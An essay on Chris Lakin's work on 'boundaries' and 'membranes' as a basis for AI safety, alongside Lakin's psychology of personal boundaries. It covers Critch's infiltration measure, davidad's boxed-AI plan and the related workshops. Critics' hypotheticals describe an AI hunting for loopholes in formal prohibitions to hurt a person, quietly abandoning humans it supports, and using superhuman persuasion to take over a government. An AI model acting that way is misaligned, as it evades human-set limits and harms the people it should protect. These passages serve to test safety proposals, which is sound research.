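# Chris Lakin's move from AI safety boundaries to the psychology of personal boundaries

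## How a psychological idea led Lakin to AI safety, 2022 to spring 2023

Chris Lakin is a writer and researcher who has worked on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from harming people, and on the psychology of emotional insecurity. Lakin has published much of this work on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, at first under the name Chipmonk. Lakin's profile there now reads "deep unlearning researcher". By Lakin's account, the psychology came first and the AI work grew out of it, although most of the AI writing appeared in 2023 and most of the psychology writing later.

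*How I turned doing therapy into object-level AI safety research* (Lakin, 2024) traces the idea to 2022, when Lakin feared that other people could take control, for instance by causing irresistible bad feelings. Lakin was also trying to control other people in order to be liked, and the attempts kept failing in confusing ways. Talking to a counsellor led Lakin to think that both the fear and the attempts rested on the mistaken belief that one person can unilaterally control another. Lakin then began to learn what others said about personal boundaries and found it inconsistent. Most of the time, people who said "boundaries" seemed to mean "preferences". So Lakin spent a few months working out a private theory.

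Around March 2023, Lakin was explaining this theory to a friend, the AI safety researcher Ulisse Mini, and joked that it might cover AI too: "Just have AI respect the natural boundaries and that's safety, right?" Mini replied that Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, had already written a series about that. Lakin, who had never wanted to work in AI safety, read the series and started working in the field.

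The March date comes from a post of 14 March 2024, in which Lakin said the theory had taken shape exactly a year before. That date is probably a little too precise. In May 2023 Lakin wrote that confusing the everyday and technical senses of "boundaries" had held back Lakin's understanding all December, which suggests some contact with the technical idea before the talk with Mini. Lakin also deleted some of the early posts, so the public record has gaps. The main order of events still holds, because the fear that prompted Lakin's thinking dates from 2022 and the first surviving AI posts date from spring 2023.

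### The natural boundaries between people

Lakin published the fullest statement of the theory later, on 23 February 2024, in *Popular conceptions of "boundaries" don't make sense* (Lakin, 2024), which sets out a view formed during the previous year or so. At least the core of it was in place by 3 May 2023, when Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) divided an agent's boundary into a unique ability to observe certain things and a unique ability to control certain things, and compared them to read and write permissions on a computer. The 2024 post applies the same two abilities to people.

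Lakin begins with an arm. You can move your arm and feel it far better than anyone else can, and the same goes for other people and their arms. Extend this from arms to the whole person and you have what Lakin calls natural boundaries: people can directly control and feel only themselves. I cannot directly control what you do, and I cannot know what you think or feel unless you somehow communicate it. Lakin thinks that many social conflicts come from losing sight of this, and lists four ways to do so:

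- I expect that I can control you: your thoughts, your actions, your emotions, or whether you like me.
- I expect that you can control me.
- I expect to know what you are thinking, feeling or wanting without your having told me.
- I expect you to know my inner state without my having told you.

Someone who tries to get a friend to do something, counts on it working, and gets angry when the friend declines has made the first mistake. Someone who is angry at another person for "making" them sad has made the second. Lakin reasons that the sadness came from the sad person's own, mostly unconscious interpretation of what they perceived, not directly from the other person. The third and fourth mistakes concern knowledge. If a colleague announces what you are feeling and you get upset, Lakin would say that part of you believes the colleague could know. A person who grasped the boundary "fully and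 unconsciously" would not find any of these situations upsetting.

Much depends on the word "directly". Threats, bribes and persuasion change what people do, but they work through the other person's decision, so Lakin can accept that they work. Read this way, the claim about actions is hard to dispute, and Lakin calls the concept "almost trivial". The claim about emotions is easier to dispute. Lakin says that the interpretation behind a feeling "could be anything". That may be true over a lifetime, but even if an insult hurts through an interpretation, the person insulted may not have been able to interpret it differently at that moment. This gap in the argument caused trouble when Lakin tried to teach the model.

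The model also doesn't cover things outside everybody's skin. A reader of Lakin's origin story asked where the boundary is when several people are stuck on an island with limited food. Natural boundaries imply that no castaway can directly move another's hand, but they don't settle who gets the food, and many serious conflicts are of that kind.

### Setting a boundary and acknowledging one

If the separation between two people is a fact about who can move and feel what, it exists before either of them speaks. Lakin therefore rejects the common phrase "setting a boundary" and holds that people can only acknowledge a boundary or fail to do so.

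Lakin gives the example of a person who says, "I'm setting a boundary here: Don't call me that name!" This speaker is trying to control someone else's behaviour, and Lakin calls this an attempt to "launder" a preference about another person as a personal boundary. A speaker who says, "If you call me that name, I will leave the room," announces only their own behaviour. Lakin describes this as offering a trade, which the listener may take or not. The natural boundary makes the offer possible, because no one else can unilaterally decide whether the speaker walks out. Lakin doesn't object to having or voicing preferences, but considers it an error to expect that voicing one will determine how the other person acts.

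This is closer to ordinary self-help advice than Lakin's title suggests. The Gottman Institute, known for its work on couples, distinguishes a request, which asks others to change their behaviour, from a boundary, by which we change our own. The psychologist Becky Kennedy, speaking in The Knowledge Project's *Dr. Becky Kennedy*, defined a boundary as something we tell someone we will do that doesn't require the other person to do anything. Both would classify the two sentences about the name as Lakin does. The therapist K. C. Davis, quoted in *Personal boundaries* on Kris Yotam's wiki, comes closer still to Lakin's view, describing a boundary as an understanding of "where I end and where you begin", including where my ability to affect my own decisions ends and yours begins. The New York Times' *Setting Boundaries Doesn't Mean What You Think* also notes the misuse, listing "Don't talk to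 me that way" among the things people say when they claim to be setting boundaries.

Lakin mostly objects to loose popular usage, and the more careful self-help writers object to it too. But their concept still differs from Lakin's. In the self-help sense, a boundary is a limit that a person chooses and then enforces by their own conduct. The person could have chosen another limit, and had none before choosing. In Lakin's sense, the boundary is the same for everyone and nobody chooses it; walking out of the room is just an action it allows. This makes Lakin's concept tidier but in one respect less useful, since knowing that I control only myself does not help me decide which remarks to put up with. People who want help with that decision still need the self-help concept, whatever they call it.

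The idea that personal boundaries are facts of nature is also older than Lakin's account of a private theory might suggest. In *Boundary Issues*, Scherlis traces the term to family therapists of the 1960s, who took it from systems theory, a general science of systems. Psychiatrists influenced by that science had pictured a person as a unit inside a semipermeable membrane. By 1991 a self-help author was appealing to amoebae and orange trees, which have physical limits of their own. Scherlis rejects this view and calls boundaries "just a wildly influential story about how people work", one that takes its moral force from property lines. This objection only partly succeeds against Lakin, because people can notice that they feel their own arm and not their neighbour's without any theory of property. But Scherlis has a point that this fact alone does not supply a rule about who should answer for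 a hurt feeling.

### Critch's definition

Critch had instead come to boundaries through game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. *«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022) starts from a gap in bargaining theory. The best-known solutions to a bargaining problem need a "disagreement point", the payoff each side gets if the talks fail, but the usual axioms do not supply one. They fix an agent's utility function u only up to a change from u to au + b, where a is positive, so an agent has no built-in zero. In practice the disagreement point often varies, though bargaining theorists treat it as a constant. For example, someone who makes an unacceptable threat during a business negotiation may be arrested, when otherwise both sides would simply have gone home. The disagreement point stays constant only if something protects it from what happens in the talks. Critch proposed that boundaries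 provide this protection, and for many people the protected place is their home.

Critch describes a boundary as some kind of layer that separates a living system from its environment, physically or cognitively, and that is not entirely a matter of the system's own judgement. Critch's examples are a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a family's yard, a digital firewall around a local network, a sustained separation between two social groups, and a national border. In the March post *Acausal normalcy*, Critch (2023) shortened the definition to "the approximate causal separation of regions" in a physical space or an abstract one such as cyberspace. Respecting a boundary means approaching it only in ways that depend on the consent of whoever is on the other side. Critch had already argued in 2022 that whether AI causes human extinction depends largely on whether certain boundaries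 hold, including those of the human body and mind.

Lakin's joke connects to Critch's series here, but the two involve different kinds of boundaries. Natural boundaries always hold, so they need no protection, though people go wrong by forgetting them. Critch's boundaries can be broken, as when an army crosses a border or a knife cuts skin, so it makes sense to ask an AI to respect them.

Critch also gave the idea a mathematical form, using a concept from statistics called a Markov blanket. This is a set of variables that separates a system's inside from its outside, so that once you know the state of the blanket, learning about one side gives you no further information about the other. Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) uses the example of someone shining a light in your eyes. The light affects your brain only through the signals your eyes send, so a person who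 already knew everything your eyes were doing would learn nothing more about your brain's response by looking at the light. Influence also passes outward through the blanket, since other people hear your words and watch your actions but do not read your mind.

Real blankets leak, which is one reason Critch's definition includes the word "approximate". For example, a virus in the air can affect people in ways they cannot control or prevent. Critch calls the inward leak infiltration and measures it as an amount of information. Lakin adds that living things work to keep leaks small. A bacterium takes things in through its gates and ion channels, and does badly if something pierces its membrane.

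### The case for "membrane"

By April 2023 Lakin had created a LessWrong tag page on the subject. Chipmonk (2023) quotes Critch's warning there that a boundary is not just an arbitrary constraint or social norm, and gives this as the reason for often using "membranes" instead. A jointly written post, *"Membranes" is better terminology than "boundaries" alone* (2023), presented the full argument in late May.

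Lakin's first complaint there, carried over from the psychology, is that "boundaries" makes people think of "you yelled at me and that crosses my boundaries", which is a social requirement and not what Critch's term means. The second is that "boundary" also covers lines that nobody maintains, such as a line on a map or the division between two similar concepts. "Membrane" suggests upkeep. A bacterium maintains its membrane and dies if it stops, and a country's army defends its territory. Lakin admitted that the new word has a drawback, since it is not obvious that a membrane can be non-physical, such as a barrier to information. Lakin also could not find the membrane in some of Critch's examples, such as work/life balance.

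Critch had considered titling the series "membranes" but decided against it. In a comment on the post, Critch explained that LessWrong readers paid too little attention to how often social norms are about boundaries, and that using the familiar word "boundaries" would nudge them to notice. Critch hoped readers would stop conflating norms with boundaries and see that norms often govern when and how to cross a boundary. In one of Critch's examples from 2022, an employee wants to hug the boss in a culture where people ask before touching. The rule about asking is a social norm, and the boundary is the boss's personal space, which the rule protects.

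Another commenter doubted that the distinction was so clear, because some people enforce their declared limits, even by ostracism or force, and those limits begin to look like defended borders. One of the post's writers answered that defending a line is not enough, because otherwise I could draw my boundary around you and shoot anyone I disliked who tried to talk to you. This seems right as far as it goes, and it shows that Lakin wanted "membrane" to cover only what is already a person's own to control, even if that person defends more.

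## The AI safety boundaries project, 2023 to 2024

When Lakin started working on AI safety in spring 2023, David Dalrymple, a researcher who goes by davidad, had already made Critch's idea of boundaries part of a plan for using very powerful AI without having to trust it. Davidad hoped that boundaries could supply the rules. Lakin collected several researchers' writing on boundaries and AI in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, with davidad's first. In many AI posts over the following year, Lakin explained this plan or disagreed with parts of it.

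### Safety without full alignment

In *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024), Lakin proposed that an agent's safety might largely consist in the preservation of its membrane. A human mind, for example, keeps its integrity only if it can resist manipulation. Preserving membranes is a more modest goal than building an AI that wants what people want, which many alignment researchers hope to do. An AI could respect a bacterium by leaving its membrane alone, without first working out what, if anything, the bacterium prefers.

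Leaving out preferences avoids much of the difficulty, because preferences are hard to discover, they often conflict, and some people want others to suffer. Two enemies can both stay unharmed even though they can't both get what they want. The drawback is that an intact membrane guarantees little. Lakin wrote that an agent with one stays safe and keeps control of what is inside, but might not get anything good from the outside world. Lakin also thought intact membranes covered only "a good chunk" of safety.

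davidad's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) gave this modest kind of safety a job to do. The plan starts with a formal model of the world. People state in the model's language what must not happen, and language models help them to phrase it. A powerful AI inside a sealed box then proposes plans for limited tasks over limited periods. A plan leaves the box only if a mathematical check confirms that its predicted consequences meet the stated conditions.

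This approach works only if someone can write down the conditions. davidad's "deontic sufficiency hypothesis" is that there is a set of prohibitions that humans can understand and an AI can feasibly obey, and that obeying them makes it very likely that humanity survives. ("Deontic" means concerned with what is required or forbidden.) Lakin's *Safety First* (2024) collects davidad's explanations of the idea, including a comparison to protecting your hearing. You don't need to understand music to know that your ears are safe as long as the sound stays below 80 decibels. davidad was optimistic about finding conditions that would hold for a few weeks, until someone found a better solution, but relying on them for decades could be risky.

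Boundaries were davidad's main candidate for the prohibitions. Under them, the AI could protect people from violence and pandemics, which come from outside, but probably not from cancer, which grows inside a person's Markov blanket. davidad also wanted to add a few positive tasks, such as supplying clean water.

An earlier version of the idea was a "night watchman", a single dominant AI that would guarantee everyone basic security and do nothing else. Lakin's *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023) quotes the goal that davidad gave the watchman in 2022. Each citizen gets a score of zero if nobody violates their boundaries and they have baseline access to natural resources, and a negative score otherwise. The watchman tries to raise the lowest score, so it can't justify hurting one person badly by helping a million others slightly. But if only the lowest score counts, a new harm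 makes no difference as long as its victim is still better off than whoever was already worst off.

davidad endorsed Lakin's post, although Lakin disagreed in it with the idea of an AI that minimises violations on its citizens' behalf. Lakin's later writing suggests a different emphasis. In *Agent membranes and causal distance* (2024), Lakin observed that it is hard to get shot when you are a thousand miles from everyone else, and that a membrane can give an agent the same protection without the miles. Here the agent protects itself. Lakin would have liked to be bulletproof and have a perfect immune system.

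A reader of *Safety First* doubted that anyone needed such a compact morality. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of text about what makes people happy. The reader argued that if we can control an AI well enough to stop it killing us, we can also tell it not to do anything its language model predicts we would dislike. The reader admitted that this would fail if the AI put much effort into finding loopholes. A short list of prohibitions is still easier to check by proof, but that helps only if the list is right.

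### How infiltration works

To make respect for a membrane checkable, davidad and Lakin needed a measure, and Critch's infiltration supplied one. At each moment t, divide the whole world into the inside V (Critch's word is "viscera"), the boundary B and the environment E. In simplified form, infiltration, the influence that bypasses the boundary, is

I(Vₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Bₜ)

The I stands for conditional mutual information. Suppose you already know the current state of the inside and the boundary. Infiltration is how much your uncertainty about the inside a moment later would fall if you also learned the current state of the environment. This equals H(Vₜ₊₁ | Vₜ, Bₜ) − H(Vₜ₊₁ | Vₜ, Bₜ, Eₜ), where H is uncertainty in bits.

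Critch's full formula divides the boundary into an active part, A (roughly, actions), which the inside mostly controls, and a passive part, P (roughly, perceptions), which the environment mostly controls. It measures how much the environment reveals about Vₜ₊₁ and Aₜ₊₁ together, so it also counts an outside force that directly takes over your actions. It combines the results for all moments, for example by averaging them or taking the maximum. A matching measure, exfiltration, covers information that leaks out, as it would if someone could read your mind. Lakin left out the division into A and P in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, where a boundary violation is infiltration across a human's Markov blanket.

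Suppose the environment is a fair coin, and its result is independent of the current inside and boundary:

- **A direct copy.** The coin's result appears in the inside without passing through the boundary. Before looking at the coin, you have 1 bit of uncertainty about the next inside state, and afterwards you have none. Infiltration is 1 bit.
- **A noisy copy.** The inside matches the coin 90% of the time. After looking at the coin, you still have about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so infiltration is about 0.53 bits.
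- **No direct influence.** The next inside state depends only on the boundary. The coin tells you nothing more, and infiltration is 0.

If the person sees the coin, the result reaches the eyes first and the brain a step later, so infiltration is 0 throughout, however much the news changes the person. Critch's measure is meant to allow this, because seeing something is not an attack, but infiltration is also 0 when the person is told a lie.

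The measure also gives an awkward result if we replace the fair coin with one that always lands heads and keep the inside state as a direct copy. The coin still sets the inside state, but you learn nothing by looking at it, so infiltration falls to 0. The measure depends on which histories of the world the modeller considers possible and how likely each one is, so it doesn't register an attack the modeller considers certain. To detect such an attack, we would have to ask what would have happened without it.

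An AI would also have to find the Markov blankets. Lakin suggested causal discovery, a family of methods for inferring which things influence which. Lakin asked a researcher in that area whether it could find agents in the real world, and the answer was roughly "yeah possibly". Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, raised a difficulty that Lakin wrote up in *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*. If a model's variables are the physical properties of small regions of space and time, no fixed set of regions follows a grasshopper, because it might hop either way. Demski later withdrew the objection. One reply to it was that a blanket is defined by statistical independence and need not be a fixed set of places, though the commenter had no full account of moving blankets either.

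### What counts as piercing a membrane

A reader of Lakin's main proposal asked whether seven actions would pierce a membrane. davidad answered with a new definition, which does depend on what would have happened otherwise. It compares two models of a person. One lets outside influences in only through the boundary, and the other also lets them bypass it. An action pierces the boundary if it makes the first model's predictions worse, relative to the second's, than they would have been without the action.

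| Action | Does it pierce? | davidad's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking, which distracts you | Probably not | Ordinary speech uses the normal channel of the senses; a sound that did damage would pierce |
| Destroying all your food sources | Almost surely not | An AI needs separate goals for food and water |
| Keeping a cure from you while you die | Definitely not | Failing to help is not an impact |
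| Enclosing your house in concrete with you inside | Probably | People can normally walk to nearby streets |
| Giving you food you would have bought | Probably not | You keep your usual control over accepting it |
| Offering a bad trade that you will accept because of an advert | Definitely not | The trader uses a tendency without having corrupted it |
| Showing you the advert | Maybe | It depends on whether the advert works as ordinary human influence does |

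The definition includes the word "normally", so it protects whatever control people typically have. Walling someone in counts as a violation because people can usually leave their houses, but davidad added that more concrete around someone already imprisoned would make no further difference. Typical control may be sensible to protect, but it is less plainly a physical fact than a cell membrane is.

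davidad called advertising "a weak point" of the concept. Existing advertising is already pretty bad, davidad wrote, and the definition has no objection to more of the same. It would forbid unprecedentedly strong stimuli, but davidad still wanted extra rules against psychological harm, including superhuman persuasion. One option was to ban autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all, which would also rule out a superhuman assistant that anyone could talk to. Another was a criterion for deception, but this requires a model of what people believe. I think this weakness is serious, because a persuasive AI would use the very channel that Critch's measure leaves open.

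An early version of *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* gave the ultimate goal as specifying boundaries formally and more or less objectively. In his own answers to the seven cases, Lakin moved away from that goal, writing, "I don't want to regard membrane piercing as a necessarily objective phenomenon." He preferred to ask who could best prevent an outcome that we regard as piercing. In Lakin's answers, if someone's talking distracts you, you should usually become less distractible, but if someone blows an airhorn in your ear, self-defence isn't enough, and society agrees to blame the person with the horn. Whether destroying your food counts as piercing depends on whether your membrane includes your property.

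This was a large concession for a project that hoped to write safety into a formal specification. If the answer depends on perspective, someone has to choose the perspective before an AI can check anything. A commenter on a later dialogue between Lakin and davidad suggested using the boundaries that the law already protects. That might work better in practice, but the law would then define many of the boundaries that were supposed to come from nature. The same commenter asked when a baby gets its own boundary and whether euthanasia always violates one.

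Lakin's proposal has difficulty even with cells. A comment on it pointed out that a cell generally takes in a virus as it takes in nutrients, without the virus breaking through the membrane. The commenter couldn't tell the two cases apart without mentioning preferences, which the membrane was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Could any definition keep people safe?

Another reader argued that no reasonably precise definition of a membrane could be both useful and safe. If the membrane were small, it would be easy to find ways to torture or destroy someone without piercing it. If it were large enough to prevent this, membranes would overlap and people would constantly pierce one another's. We would then have to ask which intrusions people had implicitly consented to, and the membrane would add nothing. A commenter replied that the reader had asserted this without a step-by-step proof, and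 that membranes might still be one necessary part of a longer definition.

The reply is fair, but davidad's answers partly confirm the charge, since an AI could starve people without piercing any boundary. davidad already accepted that boundaries were insufficient and planned to add other conditions. So the charge counts more against the hope that membranes capture most of safety than against davidad's plan, which now depends on someone completing the list of conditions.

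A third reader raised the most troubling objection, which concerns an AI that wants to hurt a particular person, Steve. The AI creates minds that Steve would care about and makes them suffer, but never tells him. Nothing inside Steve's membrane changes. The AI doesn't need to look inside it either, if someone who knows Steve can tell the AI what he would care about. We could forbid this trick, but a clever AI could think of others that no human would foresee. The reader compared the membrane to a box built to hold an AI, which may fail even after people have fixed every hole they can find.

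There are two possible replies to the example. If the created minds matter morally, they should have membranes too, and hurting them may pierce those membranes. The example also assumes that something Steve never learns about can hurt him. The general point holds despite both replies, because the AI can keep searching for gaps after the designers have stopped. davidad's plan reduces the danger by keeping the AI in a box and limiting its tasks, but a plan can satisfy every written condition and still do harm that nobody thought to forbid. The reader concluded that membranes might help against other dangers, but not against a clever AI already intent on hurting someone.

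The opposite risk is that strict respect for boundaries would stop an AI from doing good or permit it to abandon us. A commenter on the May 2023 compilation had pointed out that surgeons rightly cut into patients, and had imagined an AI that runs the whole economy until humans have forgotten how, then stops all maintenance and watches them die. Lakin replied that the patient's consent removes the conflict, and that an AI that had promised its support would be committing a kind of theft by withdrawing it. The second reply works only if there was a promise. For harder cases, Lakin considered minimising the total number of violations, but disliked how close this came to utilitarianism, and ended, "Maybe I see what you mean".

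By February 2024 davidad was using the surgeon example too, saying in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and davidad, 2024) that an overzealous protector might block a surgeon's scalpel even when the patient had asked to have a tumour removed. Critch hoped to solve such problems with "boundary protocols", rules for crossing a boundary with consent. davidad thought these would be strictly better than boundaries alone, but couldn't see how to work out the mathematics. Time was another unsolved problem. Critch's formula uses a single clock for the whole world, which davidad called clearly inadequate. davidad preferred to record only which events can cause which, while the researcher Scott Garrabrant wanted a definition that did not depend on time.

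### The workshops and the grant

Lakin organised two workshops on these problems. The Conceptual Boundaries Workshop ran from 10 to 12 February 2024. Lakin's April 2024 update lists thirteen participants, including davidad, Critch, Garrabrant, Demski and Lakin. The workshop's supporters were the Foresight Institute, the donor Blake Borgeson and the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on large-scale risks and gave $5,000.

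Lakin also sought money for later work, in a funding proposal (2023) that divided people into "chefs", who had thought about boundaries for a long time and would choose the projects, and "cooks", who would carry them out. Paying four cooks $10,000 each for a month would cost $40,000. In February 2024 Lakin received that amount from ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander. By then Lakin's priorities had changed. The people invited to the first workshop all seemed to have research funding already, and davidad had asked for a second, larger workshop.

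The Mathematical Boundaries Workshop followed in Berkeley in April. Lakin announced it as a five-day event, though the main sessions ran from Thursday to Sunday. Its goal was to develop the mathematics of boundaries for eventual real-world use. Many participants worked in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures relate and combine. davidad could not attend.

On the Friday, Nathaniel Virgo gave a talk on the good regulator theorem, a result in control theory about when a good controller must model the thing it controls. Participants liked it so much that they turned the rest of the workshop towards related ideas. Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024) reports that when a small group went through the talk slowly, each person was silently translating Virgo's terms into a different kind of mathematics. They had come to discuss what "boundary"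 and "boundary violation" meant, but ended up negotiating the meanings of "system" and "dynamics".

The group proposed settling some definitions before any further workshop. An interface would be the type of connection a system offers to others, and an interaction would be a rule for joining several systems into a larger one. The group had not yet decided how to represent time, a system's possible states, or even a part of a system. Other participants wrote about nondeterminism and about extending a law of control theory. In discussion, participants also drew a useful distinction between the boundary that separates an agent's body from its surroundings and the range of conditions in which the agent can survive. This preparatory work was still far from producing a test that an AI could apply to a plan.

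On the grant website Manifund, Lakin later reported that the ACX money had paid for the mathematical workshop and that the remainder had gone to three people:

- $3,000 to Thomas Cederborg in June 2024, for work on definitions of autonomy and boundaries.
- $3,000 to Manuel Baltieri in July, to travel from Japan to the research conference ILIAD.
- $4,100 to Tushant Jha in September, for a project that Lakin wasn't sure could be named.

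If these sums all came out of the $40,000, about $30,000 went to the workshop. Cederborg used Lakin's funding to develop the argument about Steve, one of the sharper criticisms of the idea, and concluded that a membrane must also cover the point at which an AI acquires preferences about a person. There is little sign of the empirical projects the cooks were meant to carry out. The grant's entry in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* reports only that the workshop "was completed successfully" and links to a write-up.

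### The research line in 2025 and 2026

The latest post in Lakin's collection on AI safety boundaries is *What is autonomy? Why boundaries are necessary*, from October 2024. Others have occasionally returned to the subject. In July 2025 Eric Neyman proposed a night-watchman superintelligence on LessWrong, and Lakin commented with a link to the dialogue with davidad. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, a December 2025 post, linked to Lakin's explanation of Markov blankets.

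davidad's plan grew into Safeguarded AI, a research programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. When it opened for applications in spring 2024, Lakin put its budget at more than $74 million over four years. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA announced that frontier AI had advanced so quickly that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems to use its tools, and would expand the tools themselves. It cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop a general workflow for safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now describes a focus on mathematical assurance and cybersecurity. davidad has become a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann directs the programme.

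Lakin's proposal was perhaps easiest to apply in cybersecurity. Lakin had suggested using cryptography to ensure that each process in a computer could read or change only what it needed. An engineer can decide where such a boundary lies and specify it exactly, which nobody at the workshops managed to do for a person.

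## The parallel Lakin drew, and why teaching boundaries failed, early 2024

On 14 March, between the February and April workshops, Lakin published *How I turned doing therapy into object-level AI safety research*, which lists three similarities between the AI work and the theory of natural boundaries. The theory holds that people can directly control and feel only themselves. Lakin had published it on 23 February, along with an admission that teaching it had failed. People who learned it still had the conflicts it should have prevented. The March post mentions this failure only in a bracketed aside, as something "not that related to AI".

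### Three similarities

The first similarity Lakin saw between AI safety boundaries and personal boundaries was the aim of minimising conflict between agents. Lakin thought at first that people who understood natural boundaries would have far fewer conflicts, and "took this same intuition to AI safety". To Lakin, safety looked like the absence of conflict, and an AI that controlled people or dissolved their boundaries would be in conflict with them. Preserving those boundaries should therefore achieve most of what "safety" means.

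But the absence of conflict is a poor guide to safety. If an AI persuaded a country to hand over its government and everyone stayed content, nobody would see a conflict, yet people would have lost control of their future. The same can happen on a small scale when someone always gives in to a domineering friend and so never quarrels. Lakin's theory does cover that person, who wrongly expects to be controlled, but their problem is a loss of autonomy, which counting quarrels would miss.

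The second similarity is that boundaries are distinct from preferences. Lakin quotes Critch's aim of treating boundaries as "more fundamental than preferences" and adds that true boundaries, unlike preferences, rarely contradict one another.

The AI work makes this independence harder to maintain. In *Boundary Violations vs Boundary Dissolution* (2024), written after the first workshop, Lakin separated actions that merely violate a boundary from actions that destroy it. Injecting someone with harmless saline or stealing an object from a house violates a boundary, while injecting deadly poison or burning the house down dissolves it. Lakin thought it more important to prevent dissolution. A commenter then asked about persuading someone to accept a vaccine, or eating the food in a house whose owner has invited you to dinner. Physically, the injection and the eating are much like Lakin's violations,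 but the person affected has agreed to them.

An AI could probably recognise poison as destructive without asking anyone, but to tell a thief from a dinner guest it would have to know what people had agreed to, which usually depends on what they want. Natural boundaries don't have this problem. Even if I agree to do whatever you say, that doesn't give you direct control of my arm.

Lakin's third similarity is that Markov blankets, or the related idea of causal distance, can model both kinds of boundary. When explaining the psychology, Lakin would tell people that each of them was "a bundle of communication bandwidth". You have far more influence over your own arm and mind than anyone else has, and far less over everything else. Lakin considered this basically equivalent to modelling the Markov blanket between you and other people. In a separate comment, Lakin described a landscape where closely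 connected things lie near each other and the height of the ground represents how well they can sense and control one another. You could cut out one hill and call it Bob, but you would lose a lot of detail. Lakin suspected the real structure was more continuous than words like "membrane" suggest.

But the two descriptions are not equivalent. Bandwidth measures who has more influence over an arm, while a Markov blanket depends on whether any influence gets in without passing through the surface. Suppose a doctor implants an electrode that can twitch your arm once a day. You still control the arm far better than the doctor does, so the hill hardly changes shape, but the blanket now leaks. The landscape is good enough for the psychology, which only requires that I have much more control over myself than you have over me. Leaks matter more for AI safety, where even a small one might do serious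 harm.

### Manipulation as a test case

The largest difference between the two bodies of work is that natural boundaries always hold, whereas an AI could break boundaries in Critch's sense. Lakin wrote on 23 February that other people could "always just not do the thing" you wanted, and on 26 February that boundaries could die, but did not discuss the difference. *What is autonomy?*, from that October, defines autonomy as "not having your insides controlled by your outsides" and treats complete autonomy as impossible.

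The psychological theory was never meant to deny that people can hurt each other's bodies, so poison and house fires don't bring the two positions into conflict. Manipulation is a better test, because AI safety researchers want to prevent it, but it works on decisions and feelings, which others cannot directly control according to the psychological theory.

Suppose a salesman lies about a car's brakes and the buyer believes him. According to the psychological theory, the salesman hasn't directly controlled the buyer, who could have walked away. Critch's measure of infiltration doesn't register the lie either. By both definitions, the boundary held, but this answer is of little use for AI safety, which is why davidad wanted separate rules against superhuman persuasion. A comment on *Boundary Violations vs Boundary Dissolution* describes a membrane as a filter, with the agent deciding what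 it lets through. Manipulation can lead the agent to let in something harmful without damaging the membrane.

Suppose the salesman were replaced by a system that can predict the buyer's response to any sentence and picks one that produces a sale. The buyer could still refuse, in the sense that nobody else moves their hand, but they wouldn't. "You can't control other people" could therefore mean two things. It may mean that all influence on a person's decisions passes through that person's own interpretation, which is true even of this buyer and does nothing to protect them. Or it may mean that attempts to steer people usually fail, which is useful to know about human beings but might not be true of a much better persuader.

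Some of Lakin's remarks fit the second meaning. In one LessWrong comment, Lakin described making someone's decisions for them without permission as a violation of their sovereignty, and said that violating sovereignty was "actually pretty hard" in practice. If it is only hard, a sufficiently capable agent might manage it. In the discussion of *"Membranes" is better terminology than "boundaries" alone*, one of the post's writers said that we can tell other people are sovereign because we can't control them, whereas we can control rocks. The result of this test depends on who does the controlling, because no person would count as sovereign to an agent that could control people as easily as we control rocks.

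A single concept can cover both bodies of work if it measures how far a person's own mind decides what they do. The psychological claim is then that this degree is usually high between people, and the AI safety problem is how to keep it high when one side is far stronger. But the remedies differ greatly. Hearing that nobody can control them may help people who underestimate their own independence, but it could make someone facing a superhuman persuader less wary when they need protection.

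The psychological remedy did come up in the discussion of AI. A reader of Lakin's main proposal observed that you could harm an agent without piercing its membrane, for example by killing its family. One reply accepted that this would hurt most people emotionally, but said the hurt ultimately depended on their interpretations and emotional beliefs, "which are all flexible, in principle". This view might help a person brooding over an insult, but it is alarming as a safety standard. Although the killing would pierce the relatives' own membranes, an AI following the standard would have no reason to count the survivor's grief as a harm.

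### The hope of formalising goodness

Lakin valued boundaries as a way of "formalizing badness", which leaves open what makes an outcome good. Lakin reported having become very good at avoiding conflict, but not yet having fully learned to connect with people or figured out joy. Lakin guessed that working these things out personally would also help with formalising goodness for AI. In another exchange on LessWrong, Lakin described psychology as "my other project" and hoped it would lead back to AI safety.

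The history of boundaries only weakly supports this hope. Lakin's psychology supplied a motive and some intuitions, but Critch already had a definition and the beginnings of a mathematical theory when Lakin arrived. Lakin named no comparable existing theory of connection or joy. Researchers working on goodness would also have to consider people's preferences, which boundaries had let them leave out, since it is hard to do much for people without knowing what they like. Still, Lakin offered the idea only as an intuition, and ended the post by inviting any "woo AI alignment funder" to get in touch ("woo" is slang for mystical or unscientific).

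### What happened when Lakin taught the theory

During 2023, Lakin spent six months and hundreds of hours teaching people about natural boundaries. Lakin expected those who understood them to have much less conflict, but wrote that this "did not work."

The post describes someone who had spent about a hundred hours working with Lakin on writing about boundaries, and who then stayed with people who controlled parts of the visitor's life during the stay. There was a conflict, and the visitor suddenly became very anxious that the hosts were "controlling" them. Lakin's first thought was that the visitor was *letting* the hosts do it. But the visitor obviously understood the theory, so more explanation was unlikely to help.

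Lakin eventually decided that the visitor had been physically insecure at the time. For instance, angry hosts could have stopped the visitor from going out. The visitor could have resisted at any moment but might have ended up worse off, so not acknowledging the boundary could be an advantage. Lakin admitted to guessing at what went on in someone else's mind. The visitor agreed with the explanation and found it helpful, but this is weak evidence, since people often accept a plausible account of their own behaviour from someone they trust.

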